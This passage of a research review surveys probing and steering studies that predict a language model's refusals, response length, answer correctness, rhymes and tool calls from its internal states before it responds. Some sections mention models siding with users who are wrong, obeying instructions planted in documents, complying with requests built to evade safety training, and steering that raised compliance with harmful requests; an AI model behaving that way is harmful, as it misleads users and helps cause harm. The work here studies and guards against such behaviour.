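Ri and colleagues also trained separate probes at 20 evenly spaced positions in the prompt. In all four models, these probes predicted refusals poorly over most of the prompt and much better near the end. The positions exclude the tokens that the chat template adds, so the last one may fall slightly before the pre-response position. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, saw a similar jump when predicting a model's answers to reading-comprehension questions. Probes in the first quarter of the question did little better than guessing.

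Some rise in the probe's accuracy toward the end of the prompt is inevitable, because a token in the middle can't attend to the words after it. The rise may be sharp partly because prompts tend to end in similar ways, while the words in the middle vary more and make the information harder for a linear probe to read. So the rise shows where the information becomes easy to read. Testing whether the model forms its decision there requires experiments that replace the state.

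The same caution applies to a second measure, which follows the refusals and compliances through the thinking. At each point $t$, Ri and colleagues divided the squared distance between the average states of the two groups by the variation within the groups:

$$J(t) = \frac{\lVert \mu_R(t) - \mu_C(t) \rVert^2}{\mathrm{tr}\, \Sigma_W(t)}.$$

Here $\mu_R$ and $\mu_C$ are the average states for refusals and compliances, and $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_W$ is the total variance within the groups. $J$ was high at the first thinking token, fell through the middle of the thinking and rose again at the end. Five other models, including the larger Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern. $J$ can fall without the model becoming less certain. Halfway through, one chain of thought may list chemicals while another discusses copyright, and such differences increase the variance in the denominator.

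### How much the thinking changes the outcome

If a refusal is already determined before the model starts its chain of thought, cutting the chain short should make little difference to whether it refuses. Ri and colleagues sampled eight chains of thought per prompt, cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and generated eight final replies from every cut. They then averaged $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the fraction of the eight replies that were refusals. This quantity is 0 when all or none of the replies are refusals and 1 when half are. If each reply had an independent 50% chance of being a refusal, the average would be 0.875.

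At the 20% cut, the average was already below 0.2 in every model, and it fell further at later cuts. After a correction for the small samples, an average of 0.2 could mean either that every chain leans about 94% one way, or that nearly a quarter of the chains are still evenly balanced and the rest are fully settled.

This is a forced-answer test: the model apparently had to reply at the cut without thinking further. More thinking could still change the reply, and in most of the models, longer thinking made compliance somewhat more common. The test also begins 20% of the way through the chain of thought, and when the chain is long, that is enough text for the model to have already made a decision. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that a different first sentence can be enough to turn a refusal into compliance.

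Switching the thinking off altogether gives a more direct comparison. Ri and colleagues generated 32 replies per prompt with thinking and 32 without, and found that the majority outcome was the same for between 70% and 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the pool. The changes were not consistently improvements, because with thinking on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with both harmful and benign requests, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both.

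A chain of thought can switch between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance even when the outcome is already nearly certain. Three large language models labelled each sentence in a sample of chains as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of the chains switched sides at least once. Ri and colleagues then sampled 100 replies from just before each switch and 100 from just after it. About three quarters of the switches came when at least 95% of replies already had the same outcome, and between 71% and 92% had no statistically significant effect. Some of these may still have had a modest effect, because samples of this size would usually miss a change in the refusal rate from 50% to 60%. The switches that did have a significant effect nearly always moved the outcome in the direction the text suggested.

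An auditor therefore can't tell from the wording alone how undecided the outcome is, and a probe may do better. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) compares linear probes on a model's states during the chain of thought with monitors that read the chain's text. One such monitor, GPT-4.1-nano, scored an average of 18.9 points lower than the probes on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

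The early signal also depends on how a model learned to handle harmful requests. When Ri and colleagues fine-tuned the models on safety reasoning from other sources, the AUROC at the first thinking token fell by 0.11. Methods that used the model's own reasoning left it about the same. They tested nine safety methods, which either trained the model or inserted reminders into its thinking, and none made a model both refuse more harmful requests and accept more benign ones.

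### A probe that predicts only when it is confident

A probe can serve as an alarm even if it makes predictions for only some prompts. Ashok and May trained linear probes on the state of Llama 3.1 8B at the last prompt token, in layer 18 of 32, and let each probe predict only when its confidence was high enough. Otherwise the model responded as usual. To set the confidence threshold, they drew on conformal prediction, which turns a classifier's scores into predictions with a known error rate.

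The standard version works as follows. Take $n$ prompts that the probe has not trained on, and let the model respond to them. For each one, compute how badly the probe did,

$$s_i = 1 - \hat p(y_i \mid h_i),$$

where $\hat p(y_i \mid h_i)$ is the probability that the probe gave to what the model actually did. Choose an acceptable error rate $\varepsilon$, sort the scores from smallest to largest, and let $\hat q$ be the score in place $\lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$. With 99 prompts and an error rate of 10%, that is the 90th score. For a new prompt, keep every outcome whose score would be at most $\hat q$. The result may be "refuse", "comply", both or neither.

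If the new prompt comes from the same source as the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th score, in which case the true outcome is among those kept. This holds however bad the probe is, because a bad probe keeps both outcomes more often.

The guarantee is an average over all prompts, including those where the method keeps both outcomes and so can't be wrong. If it keeps both for half the prompts, all the errors fall in the other half, and the probe could be wrong in 20% of the cases where it makes a definite prediction.

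A warning system needs those definite predictions to be reliable. In the first version of their paper, Ashok and May therefore used a different rule. They chose the lowest threshold at which at least 90% of the probe's confident predictions on the validation prompts were correct, and the probe made no prediction on new prompts that fell below it. This rule directly targets the accuracy of the definite predictions, but the standard proof does not cover it because the threshold was selected for its accuracy on those same validation prompts. Accuracy on new prompts sometimes fell below 90%, and was as low as 84% on one dataset when the probes predicted whether a model would fail to produce a required data format.

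Ashok and May tested refusals in three settings. In the first, they told the model to refuse malicious requests, and the probe made a confident prediction for 83% of prompts. In the other two, the model had to reason about a question and then either answer it or decline because it had no answer. The probe was confident on 44% of prompts in one of these datasets and just over 15% in the other. When it was confident, it was right more than 90% of the time in all three settings. According to the abstract of the published version, a warning system built on these probes made a model comply 91% less often with requests designed to get round its safety training.

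The method extends to other behaviours. Across 27 classification datasets, the probes' predictions replaced the chain of thought whenever the probes could confidently predict its final answer. This cut computation by 65% on average and never lowered accuracy by more than 1.4 points. But the probes could not predict whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly. Ashok and May suggest that a linear probe can only pick up what the state encodes well, and that a model that lacks the knowledge to answer correctly can hardly encode that its answer is wrong.

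### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

A refusal might follow from a judgement that the request is harmful, so a probe at the end of the prompt could be detecting that judgement instead of the refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two by comparing the model's state at the last token of the user's request with its state at the last token of the full prompt, which ends with the template's closing tokens. They chose these positions because models refused far fewer harmful requests when the closing tokens were missing.

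Researchers located two clusters of the model's internal states, one for harmful requests that it refused and one for harmless requests that it accepted, then checked where the exceptions fell. At the end of the user's request, harmful requests that the model accepted lay closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless requests that it refused lay closer to the harmless one. At the end of the prompt, just before the reply, the exceptions instead lay closer to the cluster of requests that got the same response. The state just before the reply therefore seems to reflect whether the model will refuse, while the earlier state seems to reflect whether the request is harmful.

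Zhao and colleagues themselves raise the objection that the model may have misclassified the exceptions. If it classified a harmless request as harmful, its state at the end of the prompt would lie near the harmful cluster even if that position encoded only harmfulness.

To answer this, they took a difference-in-means direction from each position and steered the model with it. Both directions could make the model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 2 the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1, although some of that difference may come from comparing states at different tokens. They then changed the task so that the two directions should have different effects. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.

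For a request to make a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, the model answered "Certainly", and Zhao and colleagues report that adding the refusal direction changed this to "No". Taken literally, that answer meant the request could do no harm. A direction that favours words of refusal would have this effect, but one that made the model more cautious should not.

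A reader of the forum post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* pointed out that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. One author agreed that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by prompting the words that usually express refusal. The later paper *HARC* (2026) treats the separation between harmfulness and refusal as a weakness and fine-tunes models so that the two directions move together.

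### Recognising an unanswerable question and answering it anyway

A similar gap appears when a model should decline because a question has no answer. A 2026 experiment tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the 3,369 questions of SelfAware, one of the two question datasets that Ashok and May used. About 1,000 of them are unanswerable, for example because they ask about the future or a matter of taste. A probe at the last prompt token separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy of 97.4% by layer 15, but the model declined to answer only 24.4% of the unanswerable ones.

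The model also declined 641 of the 2,337 answerable questions (27.4%), so it was slightly more likely to decline answerable questions than unanswerable ones. A probe trained to detect unanswerable questions would appear highly accurate but would not help predict whether this model declines.

The experiment also measured each state's position along the difference-in-means direction between answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable questions that the model answered were further from the answerable side, on average, than those it declined (−1.82 compared with −1.47). The opposite would be expected if the model answered unanswerable questions only when they looked borderline.

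The unanswerable questions came from a different source than the answerable ones and differ in style, and the experiment had no text baseline. The 97.4% may therefore partly measure style, and it doesn't establish that the model knew these questions had no answer and ignored this. A probe for whether the model correctly declined reached at most 74.1%. This figure is hard to compare with the 97.4% because there were only 252 such cases and a small language model supplied the labels, which the experimenter checked on only 15 examples.

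### The first-word problem

Because refusals tend to open with the same few words, a probe at the final layer can succeed by reading only the next token, without any further plan being present. The model gives token $a$ a probability proportional to $\exp(u_a \cdot h)$, where $h$ is the final state (after a rescaling step) and $u_a$ is the column for that token in the output matrix. For two possible openings this gives

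$$\log \frac{p(\text{Sorry})}{p(\text{Sure})} = (u_{\text{Sorry}} - u_{\text{Sure}}) \cdot h.$$

If every refusal began with "Sorry" and every other reply with "Sure", a linear probe could predict refusals from the model's state before the response as long as the model had computed the first word, even if it had computed nothing about the rest. Beating a text baseline doesn't rule this out, since computing the first word already takes more than counting the words in the prompt.

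In Kazei's steering experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, pushing the state along a refusal direction made nearly all the wrong answers start like refusals, but only about a third of those openings led to real refusals. In the rest, the model went on to answer. Forcing the same opening words without changing the state also led to refusals about a third of the time, so the push seems to have done nothing more than change the first words. In Gemma 2 2B, a push larger than the state itself produced real refusals 87% of the time, while smaller pushes did so 30% to 40% of the time. Pushing Qwen the opposite way turned most refusals into wrong answers but left correct answers intact, which suggests that the direction affects how the reply opens and not the facts stored in the model.

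A researcher can test whether a probe detects more than the next word by comparing it with the model's own next-token probabilities. The simplest baseline predicts refusal from the total probability of common refusal openings. If the probe does no better than this baseline, there is no reason to think it detects anything beyond the next word. The baseline has to be restricted to a few likely words, because a predictor given every token's probability could match any probe. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, computes about 152,000 token probabilities from a state of 2,048 numbers, so the full list would generally be enough to reconstruct the state.

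The other approach is to compare responses that begin the same way. A researcher could keep only the responses that start with the same few words and check whether the probe still separates those that go on to refuse from those that don't. Or the researcher could start every response with the same neutral sentence, let the model continue, and label the new continuations. The original labels may no longer apply, because an inserted opening can change the outcome, as it did in Kazei's experiment.

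Reasoning models come close to this design without any intervention, because they think before responding and the thinking often starts with the same word. In Ri and colleagues' data, that first word barely predicted the outcome, yet their probes could predict refusal from states near the end of the prompt, before the model had written the word, so the next token alone can't explain the probes' success. It could explain more of their main result, with AUROCs of up to 0.971, because that result uses the final-layer state at the first thinking token. This state directly produces the second token, which their control doesn't cover. Even the probes near the end of the prompt might be detecting a tendency to begin with a phrase such as "the user is asking me to", which made refusal more likely in Yamaguchi and colleagues' experiments.

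In Ashok and May's question tasks, the model also reasoned before refusing, and their probes were confident much less often than on malicious requests, where the reply could open with a refusal. This difference would be expected if the probes for malicious requests were partly predicting the reply's first word. But the datasets differ in many other ways, and deciding whether a question can be answered may just be harder than recognising a malicious request.

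## Predicting length, content and planned words

A refusal is often evident from its first word, so a probe that predicts refusals may be detecting only the model's choice of that word. The first word usually doesn't reveal how long a response will be, which animal will appear in a story or which word will end a line of verse. A probe that predicts these before the model writes anything must be using information about later text.

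*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to predict tokens beyond the next one, though only a few ahead, from a single state of GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", for example, the next word is "New", and the method had to predict "York" from the state at "in". The best version transplanted the state into a run on another prompt, which the researchers had optimised to bring out such information. It was right more than 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a baseline based only on which tokens tend to follow each other. The tests covered only places where the model had predicted the next token correctly, which makes the task easier. Accuracy on the token after the next one was 95% when the model's confidence in its next token was very high and 26% when it was low, so part of the signal may just be that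 "York" usually follows "New".

In ordinary text, this kind of signal fades quickly. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained linear probes on three open models to predict single tokens at increasing distances. Eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than a baseline based only on token frequency. A property of the whole response, such as its length, could be predictable from much further away, because predicting it doesn't require getting any one distant word right.

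### Features of the whole response

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, tested six such properties at the pre-response position. They used four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, along with their base models. Two properties were numbers: how many tokens the response would have, and how many steps a solution to a maths problem would take. Two concerned content: which animal the model would introduce when continuing a story, and which option it would choose after explaining its reasoning. The last two were whether its answer to a hard question would be correct, which Dong and colleagues call "answer confidence", and whether it would judge a factual claim correctly.

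The probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer, so they could find patterns that a linear probe would miss. They beat guessing on all four classification tasks, where guessing is right 25% of the time for the animal, 20% for the chosen option and 50% for the last two tasks. Predicted lengths and step counts correlated strongly with the real ones in the chat models and more weakly in the base models. The probes also kept some of their accuracy on a second dataset for the same task, such as when trained on one collection of maths problems and tested on another.

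Predictions were better for larger models within each of four model families, which ranged from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, but size did not explain the differences between families. Dong and colleagues made this comparison only for response length and the choice of animal. They left out the two properties that depend on correctness because the larger models gave too few wrong answers. They also asked the models themselves to estimate the length of their answers. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the real lengths, and most chat models did only slightly better.

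The probes' accuracy fell in the middle of the response and rose again towards the end. Dong and colleagues interpret this as the model first planning the whole response, then focusing on local wording, and finally returning to the overall goal. But they seem to have applied probes trained at the end of the prompt to these later positions. States in the middle of a response differ from those at the end of a prompt in many ways, so the probes could fail there even if the information was still present.

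A bigger gap in the evidence is the lack of a text baseline. In one of the multiple-choice questions, Sammy wants to go where the people are, and one option is "populated areas". Anyone who reads the question can guess what the model will choose. The number of steps in a solution also depends on the problem, so it isn't clear how much the state adds to what could be predicted from the prompt alone.

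Dong and colleagues call their finding "response planning", though they leave open whether the information they detected influences what the model writes. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, object to the name because a probe could predict many future tokens of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though such a model has nothing to plan.

### How much is left to write

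Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, studied length with linear probes and better baselines. They used three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and seven sets of prompts, and trained a probe at the last prompt token to predict the total length of the response. On the five natural-language sets, the probe's average error was 57% to 88% of the error from always guessing the median length.

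They examined one case more closely, Llama-3.1-8B on a set of school maths problems called GSM8K:

| Prediction of response length | Average error (tokens) |
|---|---|
| Median length for every prompt | 58.7 |
| Length and words of the prompt | 50.5 |
| Linear probe at the last prompt token | 42.3 |
| Median of nine other responses to the same prompt | 34.8 |

The last row comes from sampling each prompt ten times, and estimates how accurate any prediction made before the response starts can be, given random sampling. The text baseline covers about a third of the distance from the first row to the last, and the probe covers 69%. So the probe on the state predicts length better than simple word counts do, although a language model that read the problem might do better than either. Merzouk and colleagues also excluded responses that reached 1,024 tokens. This hardly affected GSM8K but removed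 more than 30% of Llama's responses on the set with the longest reasoning.

Two of the seven sets are counting tasks, in which the response's length can be predicted just from a number stated in the prompt. When the prompt told Llama to count down from a given number to zero, the probe's average error was 5.3 tokens, compared with 150.2 for always guessing the median length. Probes trained on these tasks did not transfer to natural language. They did not beat the median length of the natural-language set in any of 22 tests.

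A second probe read the state at every token of the response and predicted how many tokens were left. Merzouk and colleagues compared it with a simple countdown, which started from the estimate made at the end of the prompt and subtracted one for each token written. The second probe was better by more than one token in 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. On Llama and GSM8K, for example, its average error was 36.6 tokens, compared with 44.0 for the countdown. The later states therefore carry information about length that the initial estimate lacked.

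In Qwen3-4B's solutions to the maths problems, the predicted remaining length also rose by an average of 73 tokens at the word "Wait", where the model seemed to change course. It fell by about one token at comparable places. The state may encode the extra work to come. But the comparison did not control for which word appeared, so the probe may just have learned to predict a higher number at the word "Wait".

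Merzouk and colleagues then steered Llama along the second probe's direction at every token. At layer 24, pushing one way shortened the average response from 227 to 155 tokens, and pushing the other way lengthened it to 283. The effect was erratic at two earlier layers, where the same positive push shortened responses at one layer and made most of them run to the token limit at the other. The researchers chose layer 24 and the range of pushes after seeing the results, and they did not compare the direction with random directions.

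They avoid the word "plan" because none of this shows that the model uses the estimate when it isn't being steered. Steering along the direction might make the model wordier or less likely to stop, even if something else normally determines when it stops. To test whether the model normally uses the estimate, researchers would have to remove or replace the natural activity along the direction. The steering also acted throughout the response, so it provides little evidence about the model's state at the end of the prompt.

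### Whether the answer will be correct

Whether an answer is correct depends on facts outside the text, so no single word shows it. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tried to predict correctness from a model's state at the last token of the question. They computed the difference-in-means direction between questions that the model answered correctly and those it answered incorrectly, using general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. They then tested the direction on other subjects.

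Their text baseline was a classifier that received an embedding of the question, a list of numbers that an OpenAI model produces to represent a text's meaning. The classifier learned from the tested model's right and wrong answers. The table shows the range of AUROCs across six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

| Questions | Text baseline | Direction in the state |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.76–0.85 | 0.73–0.83 |
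| Birth years of notable people | 0.58–0.72 | 0.68–0.83 |
| Countries of cities | 0.66–0.71 | 0.73–0.88 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.34–0.53 | 0.78–0.86 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.57–0.64 | 0.59–0.77 |
| GSM8K | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On TriviaQA, the text baseline beat the direction in five of the six models. Some kinds of trivia are harder than others, and a classifier can learn which ones without access to the model's internals. But this helped little on new subjects, where the direction usually did better. This is good evidence that the direction tracks something about what the model knows, and not only which topics are hard.

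Neither method worked well on GSM8K. Directions computed from a dataset's own questions generally gave decent predictions on that dataset, so the trivia direction's failure doesn't mean that the state lacks information about the maths problems. Ashok and May's probes also failed to predict wrong answers, but their test was much harder than reaching an AUROC above 0.5.

The direction may measure the model's confidence in its next word. Most of these answers are short, and a model that has learned which country a town is in can give the first word of the answer a high probability. Comparing the direction with that probability would show whether the direction detects anything more. Questions that the models answered with "I don't know" lay at the far low end of the direction, which also suggests that it measures confidence.

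### Detecting a behaviour and predicting it

A direction that detects a behaviour in finished text may not help predict it. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *detection features*, which respond to a behaviour already in the text, from *prediction features*, which indicate that the model is likely to show it later. Researchers often build steering directions from finished responses, so those directions may mainly capture detection features.

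Kortukov and colleagues tested the distinction with four reasoning models and six behaviours, including refusal, siding with a user who is in the wrong, and obeying instructions planted in a document. They resampled the rest of the response after every sentence and recorded how often the behaviour followed. They trained one linear probe to predict this frequency from states at the ends of sentences throughout the response. They trained a second probe of the same design only on states from final answers, where the behaviour was already visible.

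The first probe identified the more likely outcome 64% to 91% of the time, depending on the model and the behaviour. The second was clearly worse during the reasoning and about as good in the final answer. This is a reason not to use a detector of finished misbehaviour to predict misbehaviour in advance. It is weaker evidence that the model has two separate internal features, because reasoning and final answers differ in style, and that difference alone may cause a probe trained on only one of them to fail on the other.

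The predictions were good enough to control the models. At each step, Kortukov and colleagues generated ten candidate sentences, scored each with a slightly more powerful probe and kept the one whose score most favoured the desired outcome. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B normally complied with 70.2% of harmful requests. Choosing sentences to discourage compliance lowered this rate to 29.0%, and choosing them to encourage compliance raised it to 89.5%. The method changes the text without directly editing the model's states, so it doesn't test whether the model uses the feature that the probe reads.

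All these probes read the ends of sentences, not the pre-response position. The outcome was often still unsettled at that position. When a model answered each prompt ten times, both outcomes appeared for 23% to 88% of prompts, depending on the model and the behaviour. The odds could also vary widely with the opening words. For one harmful request, the probability of compliance was 70% after "Okay, so I need to" and 40% after "Alright, so I need to".

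### Two explanations for early signals

Training can explain why a model's state holds information about distant text. The model learns to predict every token of a text, and its total loss (a measure of its errors) is the sum of the losses at each token, $\ell = \sum_j \ell_j$. The computation at token $i$ affects the loss $\ell_i$ and, because later tokens can attend to token $i$, every loss $\ell_j$ with $j > i$. Training adjusts that computation to reduce all of these losses.

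Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, proposed two explanations for why a model's internal states can contain information about later tokens. Under *pre-caching*, the model computes information that doesn't help with the next token but will help with later ones. Under *breadcrumbs*, it computes only what helps with the next token, and some of this is also useful later. For example, judging that a maths problem is hard could help a model choose its first sentence and also let a probe predict that the response will be long.

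To separate the two, Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models, in which the loss at a later token could not adjust the computation at earlier tokens. A myopic model can still read its earlier states, but it never learns to prepare them for later use. If it performs much worse than an ordinary model, pre-caching must matter.

The first experiment used an artificial task that rewards preparation. The model received a series of random numbers and sometimes had to apply a complicated function to each of the previous ten and add up the results. An ordinary two-layer model learned to compute the function for each number as it arrived and store the result. A myopic model did at most slightly better than one that always answers zero.

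Natural language gave a different result. GPT-2 with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A model that could not see earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing them. In this small model, breadcrumbs explain most of what earlier states contribute. In a second family of models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap in loss between myopic and ordinary training grew with model size.

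These models are tiny by current standards and were trained only on existing text. Hanna and Ameisen point out that in such training, the model is given the correct previous words even when it would have chosen badly. A model trained by reinforcement learning has to continue from its own words, so this training may favor planning more strongly.

### Planning a rhyme

Rhyme allows a more direct test. The end of one line restricts a word several tokens later, and a researcher can change the model's internal representation of the rhyme and see what the model writes.

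In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Before the model wrote the second line, features for candidate rhyme words such as "rabbit" were already active. A feature is a component of the model's activity that responds to one concept. When the researchers intervened on these features, the model ended the line with a different word and also changed the words leading up to it.

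Hanna and Ameisen used this result to define planning, which they say requires both forward and backward planning. Ameisen also worked on the Claude experiment. In *forward planning*, an internal representation of a word causes the model to write that word later. In *backward planning*, the same representation also causes the model to write a context that the word fits.

They then looked for planned rhymes in open Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for its rhyme sound and strengthened those for another. The two largest models then produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhymes without intervention, so they planned ahead to some extent. But the earlier words of the altered second line did not make the new rhyme more likely. With its last word removed, the altered line led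 to the new rhyme about as often as the original line did when the researchers kept steering towards that rhyme. The models mostly seemed to start the second line without preparing for its end, then attend back to the first line for the rhyme sound when the second was nearly finished.

Ma and Rui compared the information that probes can find with the information that models use, in 14 models from three families. They used probes to predict the rhyme word from the state at the line break between the two lines. They counted information about the rhyme as concentrated at the line break if the probe did clearly better there than at the first token after it. They also used activation patching, with states saved from a first line that had a different ending, such as "fear" in place of "fright". The table shows how often the model rhymed with the other ending when they replaced the state at every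 layer.

| Model | Rhyme concentrated at line break | Other rhyme after patching first line's last word | Other rhyme after patching line break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | not clearly | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | not clearly | 15% | 2% |
| Qwen3 4B | not clearly | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | not clearly | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 32B | yes | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | yes | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | yes | 78% | 0% |
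| Gemma 3 12B | yes | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | yes | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 1B | not clearly | 59% | 2% |
| Llama 3 3B | not clearly | 87% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | not clearly | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | yes | 75% | 2% |

The remaining model, Qwen3 14B, wrote the other rhyme 63% of the time after patching at the last word and 7% after patching at the line break.

In Qwen3 32B, Llama 3 70B and the three smaller Gemma models, a probe could read the rhyme at the line break, but the models hardly used it there. They could attend directly to the last word of the first line, and patching the line break does not change that word's stored keys and values. When the two positions indicated different rhymes, the models nearly always followed the word. The probe results alone would not have distinguished these models from Gemma 3 27B.

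In Gemma 3 27B, the information moved from the last word to the line break. Patching the last word at a single layer worked well in the early layers and stopped working around layer 30. Patching the line break became effective at about the same depth, with a peak of 63% at layer 33. Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads. When they let the other rhyme reach the line break only through these heads, the model wrote it 57% of the time. They used five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples for each, so the percentages are uncertain. The 95% interval for the 63% runs from 48% to 78%, which is still far above the other models.

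It isn't clear why only this model did so. Size alone can't explain it, because Llama 3 70B is larger. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) could steer the rhyme from the line break in Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model from an earlier generation, but not in Llama 3.1 8B. They also found a feature in Gemma that responds to words rhyming with "night". It was active at the line break after the first line, where a rhyme was still to come, but not at the line break after the second. The matching feature in Llama was not active at line breaks.

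A line break falls in the middle of a poem, so these results are evidence about planning in general more than about the pre-response position. Ma and Rui's probing prompts ended at the line break, but their patching prompts continued a few words into the second line, for example with "and hoped that". A chat model asked for a couplet would normally write both lines itself, so it would reach the line break well into its response.

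Hanna and Ameisen's simplest task tests for planning at the end of a prompt. They gave the Qwen3 models unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Features for "accountant" were active at the last prompt token, before the model had written the article.

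Setting such features to zero made correct uses of "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made "an" more likely in cases where a model had failed. Neither change did much when the right article was "a", which the models favour anyway. When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened the features again while holding all the others fixed, most of the benefit disappeared. A planned word such as "accountant" must therefore work largely through other features, including ones that favour a particular article, rather than by directly raising the probability of "an". In this task, the model plans only one word beyond the first. The state at the end of the prompt represents that second word, and the model uses it to choose the first.

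## Reading and steering conclusions before the reasoning

A model that writes "an" because "accountant" will follow is planning one word ahead. The conclusion of a chain of thought can come hundreds of words after the prompt, and the reasoning in between is supposed to produce it. Several groups have tried to use probes to read the conclusion from the model before the reasoning begins. Two of them also steered the model along the direction they had found, to test whether the model uses the information the probe detects.

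### Yes-or-no answers

Cox and colleagues studied Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. All five models were instruction-tuned (trained to follow instructions) but had no special training in long reasoning. They had to judge whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a statement follows from a short logic puzzle, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sports is plausible. In one anachronism question, a man speaks into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima. Each prompt contained four worked examples with reasoning.

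The probe was the difference-in-means direction $w$ at the end of the prompt, with $\mu_{\text{yes}}$ and $\mu_{\text{no}}$ as the average states for questions that the model went on to answer with yes and with no. Cox and colleagues scored each new question $j$ by the cosine of the angle between its state $h_j$ and this direction:

$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}, \qquad s_j = \frac{h_j \cdot w}{\lVert h_j \rVert \, \lVert w \rVert}.$$

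The model had to answer A or B, and the options were in random order, so the probe could not succeed by predicting a letter. With 500 questions for training and 500 for testing, the AUROC exceeded 0.9 in 14 of the 20 model-task combinations. The table gives the AUROC range across the five models, next to three measures of how much the reasoning matters. The accuracy gain is averaged over the models.

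| Task | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy gain from reasoning (points) | Answer changes without reasoning | Answer changes with false reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | −0.2 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 1.2 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Sports | 0.808–0.961 | 9.4 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 9.7 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

Cox and colleagues conclude that the probe does worst on logical deduction because models work out those answers during the reasoning. The averages fit this explanation, but the results for individual models don't. Gemma 2 9B gained 24.2 points from reasoning about logic puzzles, more than any other model, and it had the best logic probe (0.878). Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the worst logic probe (0.688). Reasoning also helped almost as much on the sports questions as on logic, though the probes did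 well on sports.

Randomness could explain part of this. Gemma 2 2B solved only 62% of the logic puzzles with reasoning, when guessing would solve about 50%, and Cox and colleagues sampled one answer per question at a temperature of 0.7. If many of its answers would change from one run to the next, that alone would limit how well the probe could predict them. Sampling each question repeatedly would show by how much.

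The fourth column comes from a forced-answer test on 50 questions that the model had answered correctly. Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis and had the model answer at once. In 18 of the 20 combinations, at most 20% of the answers changed. Cox and colleagues take this as evidence that the answer exists before the reasoning, but the model could also compute it when it has to answer. Qwen 2.5 3B kept all 50 of its answers to logic puzzles even though the probe predicted them only weakly in advance (0.690).

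Cox and colleagues did not include a text baseline. The models answered most questions correctly, so anyone who knew the relevant facts, such as when the iPhone came out, could predict many of their answers. The probe's direction seems to reflect an understanding of the question, since the output tokens favoured by the anachronism directions include words such as "impossible". Cox and colleagues suggest that the probes detect general concepts like plausibility, which determine the answer once the model applies them to a particular question, and that there need not be a separate feature for "my answer will be no".

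### Whether to call a tool

Agents often have to decide whether to use a tool, such as a search engine, or reply in words. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict the eventual decision of two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, from their states just before the first reasoning token. The AUROC was above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of these four cases.

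The prompt lists the available tools with descriptions, and a program that compared these descriptions with the words of the request might predict many of the model's decisions about whether to call a tool. Esakkiraja and colleagues report no such baseline. In the benchmark When2Call, the list of tools can be empty. About 57% of its questions call for a tool, and in the rest the model should answer directly, ask for missing information or say that the tools can't help. The second benchmark combines simple requests that a listed tool can fulfil with requests that match none of the tools, both taken from a collection called BFCL.

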